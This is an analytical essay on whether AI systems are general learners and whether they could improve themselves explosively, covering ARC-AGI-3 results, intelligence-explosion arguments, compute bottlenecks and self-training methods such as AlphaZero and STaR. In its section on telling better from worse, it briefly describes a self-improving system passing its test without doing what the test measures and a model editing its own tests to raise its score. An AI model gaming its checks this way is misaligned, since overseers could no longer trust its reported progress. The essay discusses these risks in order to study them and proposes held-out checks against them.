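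With that memory system and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even once models began to win, they would need much more exploration than people. Astra also wrote its own shorthand for the objects and rules it found. In a separate trial where it could write code, it built a program to navigate a maze and wrote more programs when guards and moving patrols appeared. It also checked its predictions against what happened next.

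This is strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what they learned in training. It is limited, though, because the score counts moves and leaves out both cost and everything before the first move. The 62.7 per cent run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, and one can't tell from a score whether they did. The hidden games are deliberately different from the 25 published ones, which reduces the benefit of such practice but doesn't eliminate it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that special software written for a few games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another.

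Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different criticism, that Astra's scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. This is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's description of OpenAI's harness, which includes memory but no advice on how to play. But ARC Prize agrees that the result doesn't establish general intelligence. The games are small, have fixed goals and always respond to the same move in the same way.

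### What a model keeps

Astra's efficiency in the games came after a huge amount of preparation. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets up to about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model, Llama 3, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because children also see and touch things and inherit brains shaped by evolution, and Llama 3 learned far more languages and subjects than any child does. But children clearly learn to speak from much less speech and text.

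A network can learn some abstract rules without so much data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It learned from only about a thousand puzzles and solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles. The result covers only one kind of puzzle, and Vakde still calls the number of examples that models need "the most important problem in AI today".

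Current models are also uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes a model that ranked first on a broad index of tests but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and three other models on knowledge work. It also had the best score on a test that covers both factual recall and invented answers, but that score was only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, a model could score 54 by answering 70 of 100 questions correctly, answering 16 wrongly and declining the other 14.

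*ARC-AGI-3* explains this unevenness by arguing that models reason well only in fields that their training covered thoroughly and where they could check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. The claim about people is too strong. The students who could check a law about cassava could not check a rule about vowels, even though the logical problem was the same. Models may depend more on familiar content than people do, but the difference is one of degree, and there is since evidence from the foundation's own games that it is shrinking.

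A clearer difference is that Astra's parameters don't change after training, even when it plays a game. It can save notes for the next game, but it loses whatever it doesn't write down. People who play fifty such games get better at them without having to decide what to remember.

Developers could keep training a model after its release, but this changes parameters that older abilities depend on. A model trained on this year's tax rules may get worse at chemistry. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* calls this "catastrophic forgetting" and describes a proposal from Google researchers to reduce it. Their system would store new information in short-term memory while in use. During periods of "sleep", it would move that information into newly added parts of the network, leaving the existing parameters unchanged, and train on examples it had generated.

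Other methods already work on a small scale. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which uses one language model to write news articles and questions for training another. The researchers tested it on invented events from 2030 to 2035, which no model could have read about. After the extra training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79 per cent of questions correctly, against 54 per cent with a competing method. It was less accurate on exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, where looking them up in a database still worked better. The researchers have not tried using Synapse to keep a model continuously up to date with real news.

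Some companies already retrain models on feedback from their users. The start-up Trajectory offers to do this automatically for open models, though people stay in charge of the process. Inc. Russia lists the legal AI company Harvey among Trajectory's clients. The claims about how well the service works come from Trajectory.

An experiment from November shows how far this is from lasting improvement. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities let a model edit some of its own 27 billion weights after testing the changes on practice problems. In eight sessions it submitted three edits, and the best raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Three smaller versions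 of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment.

### When generality arrived

If generality means breadth, the objection is now weak for work done with text or code. One model can draft a contract, translate it into dozens of languages and debug the software that stores it, which no single person can do. The objection is stronger for physical work. LeCun often says that robots still can't do what any cat can.

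If "general-purpose" means able to learn new tasks, the answer depends on how long the learning takes. In a short game, Astra learns from fewer moves than most people. Over months in a job, people keep improving, while a model needs notes or retraining to do so. Mathematicians need years of such learning before they can prove anything new. Yet OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. If so, training that ends before a model is released can produce an ability that takes people years to learn.

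The general-purpose brain was one of evolution's later products, but the objection also treats it as the starting point of the human story. For most of its four billion years, evolution worked on organisms without neurons. Somebody observing Earth two billion years ago could have correctly described its inhabitants as fixed systems fitted to their surroundings, but would have been wrong to conclude that natural selection could never produce a general learner. It would likewise be a mistake to conclude that training could never produce whatever generality current models lack.

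The objector can accept this and still point out that gradient descent has less freedom than evolution had. Mutations could change almost anything about an animal, including how its neurons learn and how long its childhood lasts, whereas gradient descent changes only the parameters of a network whose design people have already chosen. If that design fixes the parameters at release, more training before release will not change that. Somebody has to change the design, as the Google researchers propose, or automate the search for a better one, as Clune suggested in 2019.

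The remaining objection is narrower than the one about brains and models in general, and there is a fairly clear way to test it. A developer could give a model an unfamiliar job for several months and see whether what it learns there makes it much better at the work without making it worse at anything else.

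## What would a bootstrapping argument need to establish?

Bootstrapping arguments start from the possibility that AI systems might do some of the work of designing better networks. On this account, a limited system uses its abilities to improve itself or to build a better successor. The successor does the same, and after enough rounds the newest system has abilities far beyond those that anyone optimised the first one for.

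Evolution is only a partial precedent for bootstrapping. It produced brains that invented farming, science and computers, but nobody has yet used those inventions to build a much better brain. A bootstrapping argument therefore needs support beyond the example of evolution.

### Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". But a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even if it could, the improvement might be tiny or take a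 century.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into three steps: human-level AI will exist, it will lead to AI cleverer than any person, and that will lead to AI that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Each step can fail if something intervenes, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that if one system is more intelligent than another by some ratio, the best system it can design is more intelligent than the best the other can design by at least that ratio. The thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations. If each is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 are enough for a hundredfold increase.

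Chalmers adds that the process could in principle start well below human level, with any system able to design a better one, though he does not think it obvious that such a system can exist. He also distinguishes intelligence from speed. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and computers do the designing, so each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and all of them fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, and the computers might end up faster without being more intelligent.

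In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrated the question with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi could control it because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

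Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium is useful because it separates how much each round returns from how long the round takes, though he did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. Good had estimated neither quantity. Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In a "fizzle", each equal gain needs exponentially more work, so the gain from an amount of work w is only the natural logarithm of w. With 1,000 units of work, the gain is 6.908. If the system adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. In the middle case, AI gradually takes over more of an economy that keeps growing steadily. In an explosion, AI improves quickly because it can give itself a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which people never could.

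A bootstrapping argument that ends in an explosion has to defend six claims:

1. The system is already competent at the work that improves systems.
2. Its improvements reach the process that produces abilities, and not only the output of that process.
3. Each round makes possible another that is at least as large.
4. Something outside the system tells better versions from worse ones.
5. Compute, data and experiments do not become the limit.
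6. Gains carry over to fields other than the one in which they are checked.

An argument for a more modest conclusion, such as a few years of unusually fast progress, can do without some of these.

### Doing the whole job

AI research involves choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, running it and working out why it failed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that depend on one another. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

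The second effect can matter more. Suppose AI learns to do instantly the tasks that take up 90 per cent of researchers' time. The other 10 per cent takes as long as before, so research becomes at most ten times faster. If AI also learns nine-tenths of what remains, the limit rises to a hundred times. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, described the same difficulty in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He said that a model may write far more code than a person without making anyone a hundred times more productive, because its weaker judgement holds the work back.

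The amount of code that AI writes is therefore poor evidence that it is competent at AI research. Stronger evidence would be a system that repeatedly took an open question and produced a method that developers used in their next model. If models kept improving but people spent as long as ever choosing questions and interpreting failures, that would be evidence against such competence.

François Chollet raised a broader objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that what people can do depends on their bodies, their upbringing, their tools and the knowledge of everyone around them, so intelligence isn't a quantity in the brain that a designer can simply increase. A gifted child who grew up without language or teachers would not become a scientist. No individual has designed a mind better than their own, and Chollet thinks that if it happens, civilisation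 as a whole will do it.

This fits Henrich's account of cumulative culture, and it is a strong objection to the idea of a lone program rewriting itself in a sealed box. It is a weaker objection to AI systems as developers now use them, because they have learned from much of what people have written, can use civilisation's tools, and can share results across thousands of copies. Environment alone is also not enough, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra. Chollet also replied to the idea of a research community made up of AI systems. He argued that science is already a community that improves its own tools, and that it has needed exponentially more scientists to sustain roughly steady progress. If he is right, the difficulty is how much each round of research gains, whether people or AI systems do it.

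### Improving the process

A bootstrapping loop can start only if a model's work improves the training of later models. Finding a way to reach the same loss with half the computation does this, because it improves every training run that uses the method. Fixing a fault in a shopping app is useful, but it doesn't make the next model any better.

Chalmers makes a similar distinction, calling a method extendible if people can improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. A learning algorithm is more promising, because designers can change the algorithm, the data or the length of training.

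Many parts of AI development could be improved in this way. The examples in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, include training algorithms, later stages of training, synthetic data and better ways to use computing power while a model is running. The paper counts all of these as "software" because changing them requires no new chips.

Improving one part of the process may not help for long, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to be better at some parts than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total to $50.5 million. The total can't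 fall below $50 million, because the other stage still costs that much. Some parts also have a limit on how far they can improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

A developer could test this claim by training two successors with the same amount of computation, one with the AI's changes and one without. For the loop to work, the successor with the changes would have to be better, and better at research in particular, and the effect would have to last over several generations. The November experiment in which a model edited its own weights did not meet the last requirement.

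### How large is the next round?

Suppose a first round of improvement produces a gain of 1, in whatever units measure ability. If each later gain is half the one before, the total is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

The system improves for ever but never gets past 2. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the one before, the total after ten rounds is

1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + … + 1.1⁹ ≈ 16

After fifty rounds it is about 1,164, and it grows without limit. But a system can also improve itself in every round and gain little overall. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. All the generations together would add only about 21 per cent to the original system's intelligence.

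Shrinking gains don't always have a finite total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but it takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. In practice, a process whose gains shrank this way might be hard to distinguish from one that had stopped.

The result also depends on the units, as Chalmers points out. A program that handles 1, 2, 4 and then 8 requests a second gains more each time. On a scale that counts doublings, it goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, so each gain is the same. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so researchers who want to measure the loop usually measure the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computation.

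Tom Davidson asks how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. The answer is the returns parameter, r. If A is the efficiency of the software and X is cumulative research effort, then

A ∝ X^r

Doubling the effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, which is 2 when r is 1 and about 1.4 when r is 0.5.

To see why the value 1 matters, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Doubling cumulative effort means doing as much new research as everyone has done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. But each doubling makes the software 2^r times as efficient, so the same chips do 2^r times as much research in a month. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the durations are as follows.

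| r | Gain in efficiency per doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

When r is above 1, software improves faster than the research gets harder, and progress accelerates without new chips. When r is below 1, progress continues but slows. When r is exactly 1, the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. With r at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. No real system could do that, so r would have to fall as the software approached its limits.

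All this assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, more efficient software adds less to the total effort, and the loop needs a higher r to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the requirement using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. About 15 per cent more efficiency raises the index by one point, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

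The value of r is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 1.5 times, for pretraining at small scale, to ten times, for the whole of training. If research inputs tripled each year, r would be 0.4 using the lowest estimate and 2.1 using the highest. It would be 0.8 using the estimate for pretraining at the largest scale, which is 2.5 times a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the feedback is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. That may be true, but the data are also compatible with the feedback being too weak.

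### Harder ideas and faster progress

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the best-known critics of the expectation that gains will continue, bases part of his case on economists' finding that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, better AI systems will face harder problems, and their advantage may disappear.

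But ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above 1, as happened with chips. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so r was roughly 5. Progress in chips did not explode, because chips could not do the research that improved them. Thorstad's evidence shows that research effort has to keep growing, and according to the bootstrapping argument, AI will supply that growth.

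Thorstad argues more convincingly that each doubling of an AI system's efficiency might make it only slightly better at research. In chess, exponentially more computing power has produced only a roughly steady rise in playing strength. Chess ratings are a kind of logarithmic scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a steady rise in ratings can mean a large change in results. But we can't infer from this how much more research a slightly better researcher would do.

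For this reason, the most useful evidence would be the effect of better models on research. If a developer kept its staff and chips the same, the claim about returns would gain support if each new model sped up work on its successor by more than the previous model had, and lose support if the speed-ups shrank as models improved. Developers have usually increased their staff and chips while improving their models, which makes either result hard for outsiders to detect.

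### Telling better from worse

A system that tries to improve itself will make some changes for the worse, so something has to determine which changes to keep. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". In evolution, that signal was survival and reproduction. AlphaZero learned chess without human teachers, but the rules, which it could not change, determined who had won.

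A signal that is good enough at first can become inadequate later. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 50 would help. A quick test accepts 90 per cent of the helpful changes and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the others. It passes 45 good changes and 95 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted changes help. Once the easy improvements are gone, only 5 changes in 1,000 would help, and the same test passes about 4 good changes and 100 bad ones. If the useless changes do even slight harm, the system is now making itself worse. The test has to improve as the research gets harder, or the developer has to spend more on checking each change.

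The system may also learn to pass the test without doing what the test was meant to measure. Ofria's digital organisms did this when they stopped reproducing in the environment he used to screen them. A model that could edit its own tests could raise its score even more easily.

Salvaggio suspects that copies of one model would also come to choose similar tasks and ideas. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only a howl is left. The comparison fits a system that judges its work by its own opinion, but it applies less well to one that runs real experiments, since a training run can fail however confident the system was. Even then, someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and what would count as success.

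Developers can check for these problems by keeping a second set of measurements that the system never sees or influences. If gains on the first set also appear on the second, the signal is tracking real improvement, but if the two sets diverge, the loop is raising the score without improving the system.

### Can thinking replace chips?

Experiments on neural networks need a lot of computing power. If AI supplied millions of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. In 2025 this possible limit became the main point of dispute over whether software could improve itself explosively.

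Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection, which Epoch AI had raised, in a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking, all equal to 1 today. The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, then as L grows without limit its term shrinks to nothing and Y approaches

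2^(−1/ρ)

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make progress only about 6 times faster. The limit is 2 times faster if ρ is −1, 32 times if it is −0.2, and 1,024 times if it is −0.1. Small differences in ρ therefore change the limit a lot, and nobody has measured ρ well for AI research.

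Forethought gives several reasons to think AI research is less constrained than a factory. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. Researchers can also plan experiments better, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. Forethought thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion begin but might stop it later.

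The limit is also a multiple of today's speed, so it assumes that developers now have a sensible balance of chips and people. If a company had all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same formula, with ρ at −0.4, would give the absurd result that unlimited help could speed up his work only sixfold.

A sceptic can reply that some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, so progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Forethought answers that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. That is good evidence against a very strict limit. But the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same period, so a milder shortage could have slowed progress without anyone noticing.

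In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If one can easily replace the other, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. The strength of that response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Thinking can make up for a lack of chips if σ is above 1, but only up to a point if σ is below 1.

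Their main model gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, when pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee. A second model, which counted the experiments a company could run at the size of its largest AI models, gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments. The two results differ because computing became cheaper while experiments at the largest scale became more expensive.

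Both figures are uncertain. They rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power went on research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training. In their second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Their main estimate of σ also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they priced computing power differently. They describe their findings as qualitatively similar across all such checks, but 0.89 is below 1, though too close to it to be clearly different.

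In their theory, if σ is above 1, an explosion is possible whenever r is also above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software to improve at an accelerating rate even with a fixed number of researchers. Human researchers could then have set one off without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Forethought put the chance of a software explosion despite these limits at 10 to 40 per cent, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computation within a year on existing hardware. That range seems fair, given how little anyone knows. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still called the evidence on substitution inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest that companies could randomly vary the staff and computing power they give research teams and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers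 how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Time and data could also limit progress. If a full training run takes three months and nobody can shorten it, there can be only four new generations a year, however fast the research goes. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways round this. A shortage of good data could stop models from improving even if the algorithms kept getting better. The supply of chips could grow, because better AI earns money that can buy more of them, but building factories takes much longer than changing software.

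### A loop that stays in one field

An AI system could meet all the other conditions and still become good at only one thing. For example, a system might speed up the training of AI systems that themselves speed up training. Even if each version is better than the last, the improvement can be measured with a clock, and there are enough chips, the system could become superhuman at making training faster but no better at medicine or law than when it started. This would be self-improvement, but it would not produce the broad abilities that bootstrapping is supposed to produce.

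Chalmers allows for this by distinguishing a capacity that amplifies itself from the other capacities that people care about. He suggests that programming may amplify itself, because good programmers may be able to create systems that program even better. Scientific ability, wisdom and happiness may each increase along with it or not. He thinks enough of them would to make an explosion interesting, but calls the strength of the connection an open question.

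Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction in their equations, between "narrow" capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and "broad" capability, which affects the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability appears in their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms. Broad capability could stall because it needs data that better algorithms cannot supply. They think a narrow acceleration might well cover mathematics and much of programming, where answers are easy to check. The economic effects would then be real but very uneven.

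Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a similar future when Patel asked why 2036 might be less strange than many people expect. AI might be extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark, with a persistent gap between the benchmarks and the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. Salvaggio is more sceptical about generalisation, because the kind of training that has recently most improved AI's programming and mathematics depends on answers that a computer can check.

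Chalmers suggests that a system that is brilliant at programming needn't be good at biology if it can build another system that is. This may well work for subjects in which the necessary knowledge already exists in writing. Where biological knowledge is missing, the second system needs biological data and some way to tell good biology from bad, and a better programmer can't produce either by programming alone. Getting them can require laboratory experiments, which take time, or clinical trials, which can take years.

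To test for transfer, a developer could choose work with slow or expensive feedback, such as predicting which drugs will succeed in trials, and leave it out of training. It could then compare several generations of models on drugs whose trial results came in after the models were finished. If predictions improved steadily as AI research improved, that would be evidence that the gains transfer to other fields. If they improved only after the developer added training on drug trials, drug prediction would be one more targeted ability, and every other field might need its own training too.

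## How far do current AI systems improve themselves?

AI systems now contribute to their own improvement in two main ways. Some train on output that they or earlier versions produced, and others do part of the research for the next model. Experiments on this kind of training are cleaner, but AI systems doing research is closer to what bootstrapping arguments are about.

### A player that learns from its own games

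AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 and described in full a year later, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win. The parameters start out random, so at first the probabilities and the estimate are useless.

AlphaZero doesn't just play the move its network prefers. It looks ahead, using the network's probabilities to decide which continuations to explore and its estimates to judge where they lead. After 800 explorations, it usually has a better idea of the right move than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules determine who has won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

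(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move. The second part is the cross-entropy again, with the search's choices in place of the next word. A better network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets for the network.

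The network can learn a lot from the search. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in much the same way, was rated 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it. If every 400 points of lead multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, as in chess, the full program would beat its network alone about 200,000 times for each loss.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. This is real self-improvement, in a setting where a program can check the result of each game exactly and with almost no computation. But progress levelled off, and skill at chess didn't help with Go, for which DeepMind trained a separate network.

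### Self-play with words

Language has no rule that determines who has won, but some questions have answers that a computer can check. Eric Zelikman and colleagues used such questions in *STaR* (2022) to train GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on its own reasoning. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model sees a few examples of written-out reasoning and then works through thousands of questions in the same style.
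2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. Where the model was wrong, they tell it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
4. They train the original model on everything they have kept, and start again with the result.

On a multiple-choice test of common sense, this raised GPT-J's score to 72.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent after training to give answers without reasoning. A version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger scored 73 per cent on the same test after ordinary training.

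STaR checks only the final answer, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with five options, reasoning soundly on half and guessing on the rest. It gets 50 right by reasoning and 10 by luck, so one in six of the explanations it then trains on is unsound. STaR also relies on people for the questions and answers.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed that supply in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Their model invents its own exercises, each consisting of a short program, an input and an output. A computer runs the program to find the correct output. The model then has to recover whichever of the three is missing, for instance by finding an input that produces the given output. It also earns a reward for setting good exercises. If its average success rate on an exercise is s, the reward for having set it is

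1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

An exercise scores 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and zero if the model always or never solves it. This scoring favours exercises that are hard but possible. The hiders and seekers in OpenAI's game similarly kept setting each other new problems.

One version started from a programming model with seven billion parameters. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics tests. The gain in mathematics is evidence of transfer, because the exercises were all about programs. But the "zero" covers only this last stage of training. The model had already been trained on a huge amount of human text, including plenty of mathematics, so the exercises may have taught it to use what it had learned from that text.

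### Copies of copies

Training a model on its own output can make it worse if nothing checks that output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate new text. They trained a second model on that text, a third on the second's output, and so on. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers more or less sensibly, but by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

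When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose an average of one sentence in 100 is about jackrabbits, and a model generates 100 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions jackrabbits is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If that happens, the subject is missing from the next model's training data, so that model can't pass it on. Small populations lose useful mutations in the same way. Each model also adds its own mistakes, which later models learn as if they were facts.

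Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in every generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), which compares replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement adds the same amount of error each time, so after ten generations the error is ten times what it was after one. If every generation trains on the original data and everything generated since, the total error is at most

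1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's. Their experiments with language models and image models fitted the theory: performance deteriorated with replacement but not with accumulation.

Developers can keep their human text, so model collapse does not mean that self-training must fail. But even when they do, the model's error never falls below its starting level. Improvement still needs an outside check, such as the rules of chess.

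### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even when a check is available, training can only reward answers that the model produces. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

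pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Before training, a model might have a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. After training, it might solve 60 per cent of the problems nine times out of ten and never solve the others.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 99.4% |
| After training | 54% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it can no longer solve some problems that the original could solve occasionally.

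In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues used mathematics, programming and questions about images to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already find.

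Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. In one American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' answers to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) had another language model check every attempt, and counted only those with both correct reasoning and a correct answer. By that standard, the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model on this competition's problems even with many attempts. The result depends on how well the second model can judge a proof, but it weakens the claim that base models catch up.

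Longer training also seems to matter. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some puzzles, the starting model failed however many attempts it was allowed, while the trained model often succeeded. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model was weakest. It grew little or not at all in mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, which is close to what Yue and colleagues had found.

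The clearest evidence of a new ability comes from invented tasks. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names that it cannot have met in pretraining. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of the operations, and the model became better at problems that combined more than two. Training on worked solutions to the same training problems did not produce this improvement. The model already knew the individual operations before the reinforcement learning, but its ability to chain them appears to have come from it.

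Part of the disagreement is about what "latent" means. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it could in principle produce any answer. AlphaZero's first, random network could also have played a perfect game by chance, but nobody would say that mastery of chess was latent in it. Training that raises the chance of a solution from 5% to 95% makes an ability reliable, whereas training that starts from one chance in a billion does something closer to creating one. A test with 256 attempts can't distinguish one in a billion from zero, so pass@k can show that an ability was rare but can't prove that it was absent.

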